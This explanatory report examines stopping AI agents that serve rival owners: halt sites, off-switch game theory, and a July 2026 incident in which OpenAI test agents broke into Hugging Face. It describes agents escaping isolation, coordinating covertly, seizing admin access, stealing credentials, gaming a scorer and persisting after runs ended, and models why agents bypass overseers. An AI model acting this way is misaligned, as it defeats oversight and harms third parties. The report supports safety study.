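# Halting and winding down interacting AI agents that answer to competing parties

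## What has to be decided when agents with different owners must stop

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, accounts or other programs, with little human involvement. Each agent acts for a principal, the person, firm or state it works for. Firms already use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and as their suppliers and competitors do the same, agents with different principals are beginning to interact. They may trade, work side by side or act against one another. If something goes wrong, an owner can switch off its own agents, but the other side's agents keep running and any business between the two sides is left unfinished. The owners may also disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

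*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which a language model plans a step and a surrounding program carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. The legal scholar Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that, because this program is ordinary software, whoever controls its permissions can halt it by ordinary means, such as revoking a password or closing an account, whatever the model produces. For example, a model asked to send an e-mail produces only a request, and the e-mail goes out because a program with access to the account executes that request.

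An agent can also start another agent or give it a task, which makes the second agent its sub-agent. Coding agents already do this when one agent splits a job and starts several sub-agents on the pieces in parallel. Such arrangements between companies are much newer. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connected their agents deliberately, even in-house, and kept customer-facing agents to narrow tasks. People therefore have little experience of stopping agents across company lines, and much of what they know about joint stops comes from older institutions such as stock exchanges and courts.

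### A trade between two rivals

In an invented case, firm A sells machine parts through a selling agent, and its rival, firm B, buys parts through a buying agent. The two agents deal with each other on a platform that a third firm runs. Firm B has paid firm A 60,000 dollars for parts that firm A has not yet shipped. The agents have also agreed on another 100,000 dollars of orders that firm B has not paid for and firm A has not delivered. The selling agent has two sub-agents confirming orders and booking freight, and the buying agent has two searching for parts and paying invoices.

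Firm B's managers find that their buying agent has been ordering parts the factory doesn't need. They want all trading to stop while they investigate. Firm A's managers see a paying customer, $100,000 of sales and no fault in their own agent.

If one company had owned all six agents, it could have halted them itself. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance. In what they call federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. Each organisation then "loses unilateral reach", and what it can do about the others depends on the contract or the platform's terms.

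### How far one owner's stop reaches

Firm B can halt its buying agent, but that may not stop everything the agent has started, even inside firm B. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that by the time someone stops an agent, it may already have delegated work, scheduled a later action or launched a program that keeps running without it. Stopping an agent can also trigger new activity. If firm B's searching sub-agent has a standing instruction to reorder from another supplier whenever it loses contact with the main agent, switching off the main agent produces more orders. Someone has to disable that instruction before the main agent is switched off.

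The stop controls in agent software are also weaker than their names suggest. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used toolkits for building agents and found that none guaranteed that pausing, cancelling or timing out a run would stop its payments, e-mails and other outside effects.

When one company tells another company's system to stop work, the instruction is only a request. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Its *Tasks* documentation, which covers long-running jobs, describes cancellation as "cooperative", meaning that the server running the job acknowledges the request but is "not obligated to stop the work". *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, likewise provides for an attempt to cancel but doesn't guarantee that it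 will succeed.

Zhu and Wang describe a case in which every local sign of a successful stop is accurate, yet the stop has not succeeded. A remote worker program serves two authorities. An agent acting under the first has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider. The controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's access token and sees the local process exit. But the message is still in the queue, and the worker can still turn the reservation into a binding transaction. Shutting down the worker would be the wrong remedy, because it may also be doing valid work for the second authority, which has not asked anyone to stop.

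Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, measured stopping too little and stopping too much in a smart-home system. A planning agent gave a corrupted schedule to an assistant that controlled a lamp, while a separate automation agent ran other devices and never read the schedule. When the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant began work, doing nothing let 13 faulty lamp commands through per run. Blocking the planner's output let through the same 13, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking all device commands protected the lamp but also stopped the automation agent's ten unaffected commands. The paper's own system, which records what each agent has read and blocks only the affected actions, stopped all the faulty commands and left the other ten alone. However, it needs trusted software on every host machine to carry the agents' messages and outside actions,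 and a central coordinator to collect the machines' logs and send back orders to stop. Firms A and B have no such coordinator, and to get one, each would have to let an outsider see its agent's dealings.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent. A halt at any one of them can leave some activity going, and several firms usually control the six between them.

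| Site | What a halt there does | What can carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions that the model has already issued | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Cuts the agent's program off from a tool | The program can retry, or find another tool or route | The firm that deploys the agent |
| The server running the agent program | Shuts the program down | The program can start again on another server | The deploying firm or its cloud operator |
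| The servers running the model | Ends the model's answers to requests | The program, with tool requests already sent | Model provider |
| The chips | Withholds processing power | Chips already in use, since export controls govern who acquires them and not how they run | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Cuts electricity to the equipment | Effects in other systems; the cut may also corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

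Suppose firm B asks its model provider to cut off the buying agent. The agent's model has just requested 20,000 dollars' worth of parts, and firm B's program has passed the request to the platform. Firm A's selling agent, which runs on firm A's account, has accepted it, and firm A's freight sub-agent is booking a lorry. None of these steps needs firm B's model any longer, so the provider can cut it off completely and the purchase still proceeds.

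A single action could reach both firms' agents only at a point they share. If both rent the same model, its provider could stop both at once, though shutting down the service itself would also cut off every other customer. The trading platform is a more promising place to act. It could close the channel through which the two agents communicate, which would end new dealings between A and B without affecting anyone else's, but would not recall the lorry. Such channels are a later addition to Perez's list, which is not exhaustive. Among the forty instruments surveyed, Perez found no law or standard that provides for a halt at several sites at once.

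### Halting, holding and settling

A halt makes agents stop acting, either temporarily or permanently. Two other jobs remain after it, and a person well suited to one of the three may be a poor choice for the others.

Somebody has to hold the stopped agents and their records. In engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm, including harm caused by the stop itself. Reaching one takes care because a power cut that ends the activity may also destroy the logs that would show who ordered what. Lu wants those records kept out of the agents' reach, and wants people to check the configuration and any saved instructions or shared memory before anything restarts. Rival firms won't hand their records to each other, because firm A's may reveal the lowest price it would accept and firm B's the highest it would pay. A custodian could hold the records instead.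 This is a third party who takes control of a disputed asset or system and preserves or runs it for everyone with a claim on it.

Someone also has to settle unfinished business. Parts that have been paid for must be delivered or the money returned, and open orders must be completed or cancelled. This orderly ending is called a wind-down, and a neutral administrator is a third party who carries it out under rules the parties set in advance. A halt only freezes firm B's 60,000 dollars wherever they are, and technical proof of the halt does not settle what is owed. Zhu and Wang propose a certificate that an authority can cause no further transactions, but they state that it does not establish that earlier transactions were reversed or that the business was completed.

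### Perez's four questions

A kill switch lets an authorised party stop a particular system on command. It solves at most the technical part of the problem. Perez argues that stopping is a legal and institutional practice, and that any arrangement for it must settle four questions: what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator with an emergency button. The button stops the escalator at once and generally safely, anyone present may press it, and the danger is visible and takes no expertise to recognise. A chemical plant is harder because an abrupt halt can release the gas or heat that the operators want to contain, so trained staff must shut it down in a set order. On a railway, one stopped train affects the trains behind it. Perez argues that agents can pose all these difficulties together,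 and that a capable system may also act to evade the stop.

*What can technically be stopped* covers where a stop can be applied, how quickly it takes effect, and what damage the stop itself may do. Firm B can revoke its own agents' access within minutes, and the platform can close the channel, but neither can control firm A's freight bookings.

*Who may stop it* is disputed even within one company. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should stop an agent that is part of purchased software. With two owners, one may object, and the rules have to determine whether the objection counts. They must also include a way to verify who is giving the order. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed a display name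 to match the owner's. A forged stop order would be an easy way for a company to put a competitor out of the market for an afternoon.

The question of *on what evidence* to stop is difficult for firm B. It can show that the parts ordered are ones its factory does not need, but to firm A those orders look normal. A buyer who regrets a price also has a strong incentive to report a malfunction. Perez finds that existing AI rules often leave the regulated firm to judge whether the threshold for stopping has been crossed. Between trading partners, the same arrangement would let firm B approve its own excuse for leaving a bargain. Requiring firm A's consent creates the opposite problem, because firm A profits from each faulty order and so has a reason to refuse.

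*Whose knowledge counts* matters because no party has all the information. Each firm knows its own agents' instructions, while the platform sees the messages and trades but not the reasons behind them. The companies that supply the models may understand a fault better than either firm, but they have their own interest in keeping the service running.

### What each firm stands to gain or lose

If only firm A stops, its agents take on no new commitments, and it keeps the 60,000 dollars for now. Firm B's paying sub-agent may keep paying invoices for the open orders as they fall due. In the worst case, firm B has paid 160,000 dollars for parts that nobody is shipping, and its searching sub-agent may buy the same parts again elsewhere because it gets no answer. Firm A risks losing the 100,000 dollars of sales and facing a claim for late delivery.

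If only firm B stops, it achieves its aim of ending the unwanted ordering, but firm A's freight sub-agent may still send out everything on its list. Firm B would then get the parts it paid for and possibly another 100,000 dollars' worth that it does not want and that its halted agent will not pay for. Firm A now bears the risk of not being paid for those extra parts. Firm A's agent could instead treat the silence as a cancellation and sell scarce stock to someone else, and firm B would have no agent running to object. The usual professional advice, which the security executive Jason Rebholz gives in IT Brew, is to control your own agents and keep outsiders' agents out. That would protect firm B's computers but would not recover the 60,000 dollars that firm A holds.

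If both agents stop at once, and all four sub-agents stop with them, neither firm's exposure grows. Both firms lose trading time, and firm A may lose the open orders. Firm A still has the advantage, because it holds both the money and the parts. If nobody settles the payment, firm B loses 60,000 dollars and firm A gains the same amount, less any later lawsuit costs.

Firm B can foresee this, and it affects whether firm B agrees to stop. Assume that the parts would certainly arrive if the agents kept running, and let *p* be the chance that firm B recovers its parts or its money after a halt. Agreeing to halt before shipment then costs firm B an average of (1 − *p*) × 60,000 dollars, which is 6,000 dollars if *p* is 0.9 and 30,000 dollars if *p* is 0.5. A firm that considers only its own finances will keep a faulty agent running as long as it expects the fault to cost it less than the halt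 would. If firm A has shipped goods on credit, it has this reason to hesitate and firm B does not. The firm that performs first stands to lose the most from a halt, and a credible promise of settlement makes it easier for that firm to accept one.

One remedy is to keep the money out of both firms' hands until delivery. Perez suggests that for specified actions the law could require an interval between an instruction and its irreversible effect, for example by delaying the final settlement of a transfer. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes a commercial version, in which a software contract on a blockchain holds the buyer's payment in escrow. An operator watches for evidence of delivery and then either releases the money to the seller or voids the charge. If firm B had paid this way, firm A would not have had the 60,000 dollars after a halt and would have had much less reason to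 delay. However, the design treats the seller's own order system as authoritative on whether delivery took place and how much is refundable, and an arbiter to hear challenges is optional. Without an arbiter, firm B's refund would depend on firm A's records.

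## Why agents that accept a stop alone may not accept it beside others: the multi-agent off-switch game

Firms A and B disagree about stopping because their interests differ. But agents working together can fail to stop even when one firm owns them all and each works for that firm's benefit. An agent is corrigible if it prefers to wait for its overseer's decision, including a decision to switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents can each be corrigible alone and still bypass the overseer once they work side by side. Its model extends an older one with one agent and one human.

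### One agent and one overseer

An agent can't reach its goal after someone has switched it off, so almost any fixed goal gives it some reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a way round this. They studied an agent whose only aim is to benefit a human, but which is unsure how much the action it is considering is worth to her. The agent has three choices:

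- *Act*: bypass the off switch and go ahead.
- *Wait*: propose the action and let the human either approve it or switch the agent off.
- *Off*: shut itself down, which is worth zero.

Suppose firm B's buying agent is considering an order that has an even chance of earning the firm 10,000 dollars or losing it 6,000. Placing the order immediately is worth 2,000 dollars on average. If the agent waits, a manager who can tell good orders from bad ones will approve the order if it would earn money and block it if it would lose money. Waiting is therefore worth half of 10,000 dollars, or 5,000, on average.

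Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse for the agent than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action might help or might do harm. The proof depends on the agent treating the human's decision as information about what she wants. An agent that expected to be switched off at random would gain nothing by leaving the switch working.

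Real managers make mistakes. If firm B's manager decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 5,000 − 8,000*e* dollars, which is less than the 2,000 dollars from acting once *e* passes 37.5 per cent. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because only the car has a clear idea of what it should do.

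A designer could make an agent so unsure of itself that it always waits, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the agent less useful. The loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from.

### How confident an agent can be and still wait

Agrawal and colleagues worked out exactly where an agent stops waiting. In their model, the agent's belief about the value *u* of its action is a normal distribution (a bell curve), N(μ, σ²), where the mean μ is its best guess and the standard deviation σ measures how unsure it is. The human approves the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*/β)), where β measures her irrationality. If an action would lose β (*u* = −β), she still approves it 27 per cent of the time. As β approaches zero, she stops making mistakes, and as it grows, her decisions come closer to a coin toss.

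The agent waits if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

If μ is above this range, the agent acts without asking. If μ is below it, the agent shuts itself down.

If the buying agent expects an order to be worth 8,000 dollars, with a standard deviation of 10,000, and its manager has a β of 5,000, the threshold is 100,000,000 divided by 10,000, or 10,000 dollars, so the agent waits. If the manager's β were twice as high, the threshold would fall to 5,000 dollars and the agent would place the order itself. Greater confidence has a stronger effect, because the threshold depends on the square of the standard deviation. Halving the standard deviation would lower the threshold from 10,000 dollars to 2,500.

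The proof compares waiting with acting when μ is positive. The net loss from waiting instead of acting is the average of *u*/(1 + e^(*u*/β)), where good actions that the human wrongly blocks count as losses and bad actions that she rightly blocks count as gains. Agrawal and colleagues rewrite this average using a normal curve centred on μ − σ²/2β instead of μ. The remaining expression has equal and opposite values at *u* and −*u*, so the gains and losses cancel exactly when the new centre is zero, or μ = σ²/2β. If μ is higher, the losses exceed the gains.

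This formula holds only for the bell curve and the particular pattern of human error. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) solved the single-agent game for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and they regard both assumptions as typically unrealistic. In their solution, the agent's choice depends on five statistics. The simple threshold is therefore better for seeing the direction of each factor's effect than for setting a real agent's limits.

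### Two agents and two advertising campaigns

Agrawal and colleagues' main example is a firm deciding whether to run two advertising campaigns. Each campaign has its own agent, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can act, which launches its campaign and overrides the manager's kill switch; wait, which leaves the decision to her; or switch off, which scraps its campaign for good. If only one campaign runs, the firm earns that campaign's profit or loss, *u*₁ or *u*₂. If both run, they share a budget, 40 per cent for campaign 1 and 60 per cent for campaign 2, and the firm earns 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂.

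Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign, with a belief of N(0.48, 1), and pessimistic about the other agent's, with a belief of N(−0.48, 1). The manager's β is 1, which puts the threshold for a lone agent at 0.5. The table gives the average profit each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
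| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

The right-hand column shows how agent 1 behaves alone. It expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. The bottom row has the same figures for agent 2.

Now suppose that both agents plan to wait. Agent 1 can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting instead. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Agent 1 now expects −0.10, but going back to waiting would lower that to −0.18. Neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice, so both acting is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only pure equilibrium in the table, where "pure" means that each agent settles on a single option instead of choosing at random.

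Each agent stops waiting to prevent the manager from running the other agent's campaign alone. If agent 2 launches its campaign and agent 1 waits, the manager can run campaign 2 alone or run both. Agent 1 expects campaign 2 alone to lose money, so it launches its own campaign to rule that out. Agent 2 reasons the same way about campaign 1.

Both agents expect less from this outcome than from waiting together, which would be worth 0.39 to agent 1 and 0.40 to agent 2. Yet their interests don't conflict, since the firm's actual earnings count equally for both agents and the manager. They disagree only about which campaign is the good one, and neither trusts the manager enough to let her pick. If the manager never made mistakes, neither agent could lose by waiting, because she would always choose the best combination still open to her.

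### When waiting alone guarantees waiting together

If each campaign had its own full budget, running both would earn *u*₁ + *u*₂. Agent 1 would then expect a launch of campaign 2 to cost the firm 0.48, whatever agent 1 did with its own campaign. If agent 2 acted, agent 1 would expect 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 from acting and 0.49 − 0.48 = 0.01 from waiting. It would still prefer to wait, by the same 0.01 as when it is alone.

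Agrawal and colleagues proved that when payoffs add up, agents that are corrigible alone stay corrigible whatever the others do. If each agent strictly prefers waiting when it is alone, waiting together is the only pure equilibrium. When two agents both wait, the manager chooses among four combinations, but additive payoffs let her make a separate yes-or-no decision about each agent. The other agent's contribution is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. The theorem covers any number of agents and doesn't require bell-shaped beliefs.

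Additive payoffs are plausible when agents' work never overlaps, but much less so when the agents share a budget, compete for the same stock or trade with each other.

For other kinds of payoff, Agrawal and colleagues give a test that they call the marginal contribution principle. Let *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) be the payoff when both agents act. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's own action adds

*z* = *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) − *u*₂.

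If agent 2 acts, agent 1 waits exactly when it would wait alone with an action worth *z*. If payoffs are additive, *z* equals *u*₁, so the test is the same as for a lone agent.

In the advertising case, *z* for agent 1 is 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂). Agent 1 expects the two campaigns to differ by 0.96, so the mean of *z* is 0.384. If the two profits are independent, the variance of *z* is 0.32, which gives a threshold of 0.16. The mean is well above the threshold, so agent 1 is too confident to wait. For agent 2, *z* is 0.6(*u*₂ − *u*₁), with a mean of 0.576 and a threshold of 0.36, so it doesn't wait either. Both means exceed their thresholds for two reasons. The agents' disagreement doubles the difference that each sees between the campaigns, and the shared budget shrinks the variance more than the mean, since multiplying a payoff by 0.4 multiplies its variance by 0.16.

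The failure persists even when the means are further inside the 0.5 threshold. With means of 0.35 and −0.35, each agent would wait if alone, but acting together is still an equilibrium because agent 1's *z* has a mean of 0.28 against a threshold of 0.16, and agent 2's has a mean of 0.42 against 0.36. A more reliable manager would help more. If β were 0.4 instead of 1, the thresholds for the original beliefs would rise to 0.4 and 0.9, and each agent would wait even if the other acted.

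Much smaller departures from additivity can also break the guarantee. Suppose that running both campaigns earns *u*₁ + *u*₂ plus a fixed bonus of 0.15. An agent with a mean of 0.4 waits when it is alone, but beside an agent that acts, the bonus raises its mean to 0.55 and it acts too. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive theorem "knife-edge" for this reason, and the term fits the guarantee, since any bonus, however small, will cause some agent close enough to the threshold to act. The term fits individual agents less well, because one with a mean of 0.2 would reach only 0.35 with the same bonus and would still wait. A designer who keeps agents' means well below the threshold can therefore tolerate some interaction between the agents.

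Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same kind of failure with several other ways of combining payoffs, including taking the larger or the smaller of the two, and they call it "the norm". The published plots of failures cover only the 40/60 split. The plots show which beliefs lead to failure, but nobody yet knows how often real agents would hold such beliefs.

### Two nations in a cyber crisis

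An earlier version of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) has an example closer to the problem of competing owners. Two nations each have an agent that must respond to a cyber crisis, and each agent can act immediately or wait for human approval. The table leaves out a third option, switching off, and lists Nation 1's payoff first.

| | Nation 2's agent waits | Nation 2's agent acts |
|---|---|---|
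| **Nation 1's agent waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 4 |
| **Nation 1's agent acts** | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |

If nation 2's agent waits, nation 1 gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting. If nation 2's agent acts, nation 1 gets 2 by waiting and 3 by acting. Each side does best by doing what the other does, so there are two equilibria, one in which both agents wait and one in which both act. Both nations prefer the first, but a nation whose agent waits while the other acts gets the worst payoff in the table.

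The nations' problem is trust, though they don't need much of it. Let *q* be the probability, in nation 1's view, that nation 2's agent will wait. For nation 1, waiting is then worth 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) and acting is worth 4*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so waiting is better whenever *q* is above one third. If each government could check that the other's agent was waiting, that would be enough to keep both at the better equilibrium.

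### When acting first pays more

In that table, a nation that knows its rival is waiting has no reason to act. In a real crisis, though, an agent might gain more than it would from joint restraint by disabling the rival's network while the rival's officials were still deciding what to do. To extend the paper's example, suppose that acting while the other agent waits yields 7 instead of 4. Every other payoff stays the same, including those against an agent that has switched off, so each agent would still wait if it were alone.

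Mutual waiting is no longer stable. Acting yields 7 rather than 6 if the other agent waits, and 3 rather than 2 if it acts. Each side therefore does better by acting whatever the other does, and both nations end up with 3 when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Checking on the other side no longer helps, because a nation that knows its rival is waiting gets its highest payoff by acting.

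A penalty for acting can fix this. With a penalty of *k*, acting yields 7 − *k* if the other agent waits and 3 − *k* if it acts, while waiting yields 6 and 2 respectively. So any penalty above 1 makes waiting the better choice whatever the other agent does. With a penalty of 2, for example, acting yields only 5 or 1. The same penalty would also solve the trust problem in the original table, because acting together would no longer be an equilibrium.

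The average penalty must exceed 1, counting violations that nobody detects or proves. If one violation in four leads to a penalty, the penalty must be above 4. It must also apply when both sides act. If each side can excuse itself by pointing to the other's violation, acting still yields 3 rather than 2 when the other side acts, and the nations face the problem of trust again.

Compensation also works, if an agent's owner must pay the other side damages of more than 1 when its agent acts while the other waits. With damages of 2, the side that acts alone gets 5, which is less than the 6 it would get by waiting too. The side that waits alone gets 4, which is more than the 3 it would get by acting too. Waiting is again best whatever the other side does, and no penalty is needed when both sides act. But the parties would have to agree on which of them broke the halt, and firms A and B can't agree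 on whether the orders are faulty.

A deposit also requires someone with the power to collect it. A trading platform could take one from each firm before letting its agent in. Two rival states usually have no authority above them that could do this, so they would have to change the payoffs in some other way, perhaps with a switch they hold jointly.

### What the model leaves out

The published theorems don't apply directly to firms A and B because they assume a single overseer and a single real payoff that everyone shares. The two-nation example is an illustration outside the formal model. Agrawal and colleagues leave settings with several principals to future work. They expect these to be harder because agents can refuse to wait even with one principal, which is equivalent to several who want the same thing and coordinate perfectly. But separate owners can sign contracts with each other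 and put up deposits, and the model includes neither.

The nearest earlier work, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), models two games. In the first, two agents can each ask one human for guidance. In the second, a defending agent can ask for guidance but its attacker can't. Under some conditions in the first game, an agent becomes *more* willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational. This reverses the single-agent result and suggests that intuitions about one agent are a poor guide to two. Neither game covers two owners who must agree on a stop, because the first has only one human and the second gives only the defender an overseer.

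In Agrawal and colleagues' model, the agents also choose simultaneously and can't communicate. If one agent moved first, it might credibly show that it was willing to wait. Messages might help agents settle on waiting together, but an agent could also use them to mislead. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied agents that know things their overseer doesn't. They found that allowing limited communication can make such an agent defer less, even with only one agent and one human. They also found that such an agent sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when it is helping a perfectly rational human.

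The model also holds beliefs fixed. Each advertising agent knows that the other holds the opposite view of both campaigns, but neither changes its mind. If they treated each other's opinions as evidence and both moved to the midpoint, they would expect zero from each campaign. The mean of *z* would then be zero for both, and each would wait even if the other acted.

Nobody has shown that agents built on language models weigh their options the way these games assume. There is some evidence that other agents affect how they respond to a shutdown. In September 2026, Knecht, Schaller and colleagues found that some models interfere with another agent's shutdown, as Financial Express reported. The games also assume that an agent can bypass its overseer, which an owner can often prevent by limiting its own agent's permissions.

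## One firm's agents inside another firm's systems: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's limits on its agents failed, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, so it could not invoke a contract or a platform's rules against their owner. It could defend its systems, but only OpenAI could switch the agents off. For more than a week, OpenAI did not know its agents were involved.

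The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. The investigation found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared software store and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

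The timeline below combines that investigation with OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises a later, more detailed account by Hugging Face. Times are in UTC.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff let the test run continue | |
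| 5–7 July | Staff take the shared store offline, rebuild it and resume testing | |
| 11 July | Tests continue | Agents get into production systems |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at once | The remaining agents carry on |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Tests continue | Last recorded agent action, after staff cut network access |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the attack, source unknown |
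| 17 July | Staff contact Hugging Face as a customer | |
| 19 July | Alert at 12:03; staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and get in touch | The two companies match their evidence |
| 21 July | The company discloses its role | |

### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led responders to the same kind of activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, even though nobody had authorised what the agents were doing.

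OpenAI halted some of this activity on 5 July, after the agents overloaded the shared store and made it unavailable. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. The responders took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI, the incident response leaders did not yet see how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

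Testing resumed on 7 July with a clean store and some of the weaknesses repaired. By the end of the next day, agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board. OpenAI notes that it had trained the research model behind most of this activity while agents could use the earlier board. The model may therefore have learned this behavior in training, in which case wiping the store could not remove it. A check before restarting agents would have to cover what the model had learned as well as its files and permissions.

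### What Hugging Face could stop

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were working through a Modal customer's rented workspace. Modal could shut the agents out of that workspace without knowing who owned them.

These measures did not switch off any model. Wijk and colleagues found agents that noticed they had lost access and stayed ready to continue. One attributed an error message to an overloaded service and planned to wait until it recovered. Another considered replacing an expired access token. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion, but the agents could still have looked for another way in or turned to another target.

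Much of the activity had also ended before Hugging Face acted. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, and by early that morning all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had gone. The investigators don't know why. They did not check how each run ended, but they think an outside process probably killed the runs, because the agents had not discussed a shared deadline. If they are right, the largest halt of the incident came a week before OpenAI knew its agents were attacking anyone.

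Even after that halt, enough agents were still running to do serious damage. According to OpenAI's record, they downloaded Hugging Face's private source code about 23 hours later. Agents that share their findings can carry on without their coordinators, so halting most of a group may not protect the victim.

### What OpenAI could stop

OpenAI could end the test runs, but it took longer to find everything it had to stop. It halted active ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked new ones the next day. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version from the same family.

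An agent's work also remained after the agent was stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had also set up automatic messages that went out after their runs ended.

On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found security keys that earlier agents had left in the shared store and used them to regain administrator access. The two groups did not need to communicate or even run at the same time. Halting the agents therefore also required cleaning up the store, because until someone did, a new group could continue from where an old one had stopped.

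The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that on 20 July OpenAI also had to shut down the entire service that ran its training environments, which it brought back with restrictions. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, paused for two weeks on OpenAI's newest models intended for release.

### The cost of not knowing whom to call

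OpenAI decided to begin stopping the tests a little over six days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face. It did so because of an alert about its own systems, not because of Hugging Face's public disclosure, which came in the middle of that period.

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data, but neither company made the connection. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while handling its own incident. It had also seen the address of OpenAI's software store and the same outside storage account in its evidence. Once the companies compared these details, they could establish the link within a day.

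An earlier comparison would probably have done little to shorten the intrusion. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had detected the attack earlier that week, and it shut the agents out on 13 July, the first day of that week. The delay mattered more after the intrusion. Hugging Face had to treat the attacker as unknown and possibly hostile, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI kept running tests with the same weaknesses, and on 19 July agents broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure. If someone at Hugging Face had been able to identify and reach the right team at OpenAI on 13 July, OpenAI could have stopped its tests before then.

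Three things were missing, and one was a way to identify the agents. Hugging Face saw many short-lived computing environments and public services, but nothing that reliably identified an owner. It could not tell whether it was dealing with a commercial model that someone had manipulated or a model that anyone could download. Labeling each agent might not have helped, because these agents worked through other people's accounts and computers, where a label could easily have been lost.

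The second was a contact who would treat the question as a possible emergency. Hugging Face could, for example, have sent AI developers a list of credentials it had already revoked, and each developer could have searched its records for them. A thief could do little with revoked credentials, but a match would point to the agents' owner.

The third was a duty to search and answer. A developer that finds a match has to admit that its agents broke into another company, and may face claims for damages. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the incident was likely to raise questions of liability, although Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role one day after the match. A less forthcoming owner could have stopped its agents without telling the victim, leaving it to keep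 looking for an attacker.

In its investigation, Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it could run on its own machines. A victim trying to identify an agent's owner may need such a model ready in advance.

### Thirty minutes to decide and 35 seconds to stop

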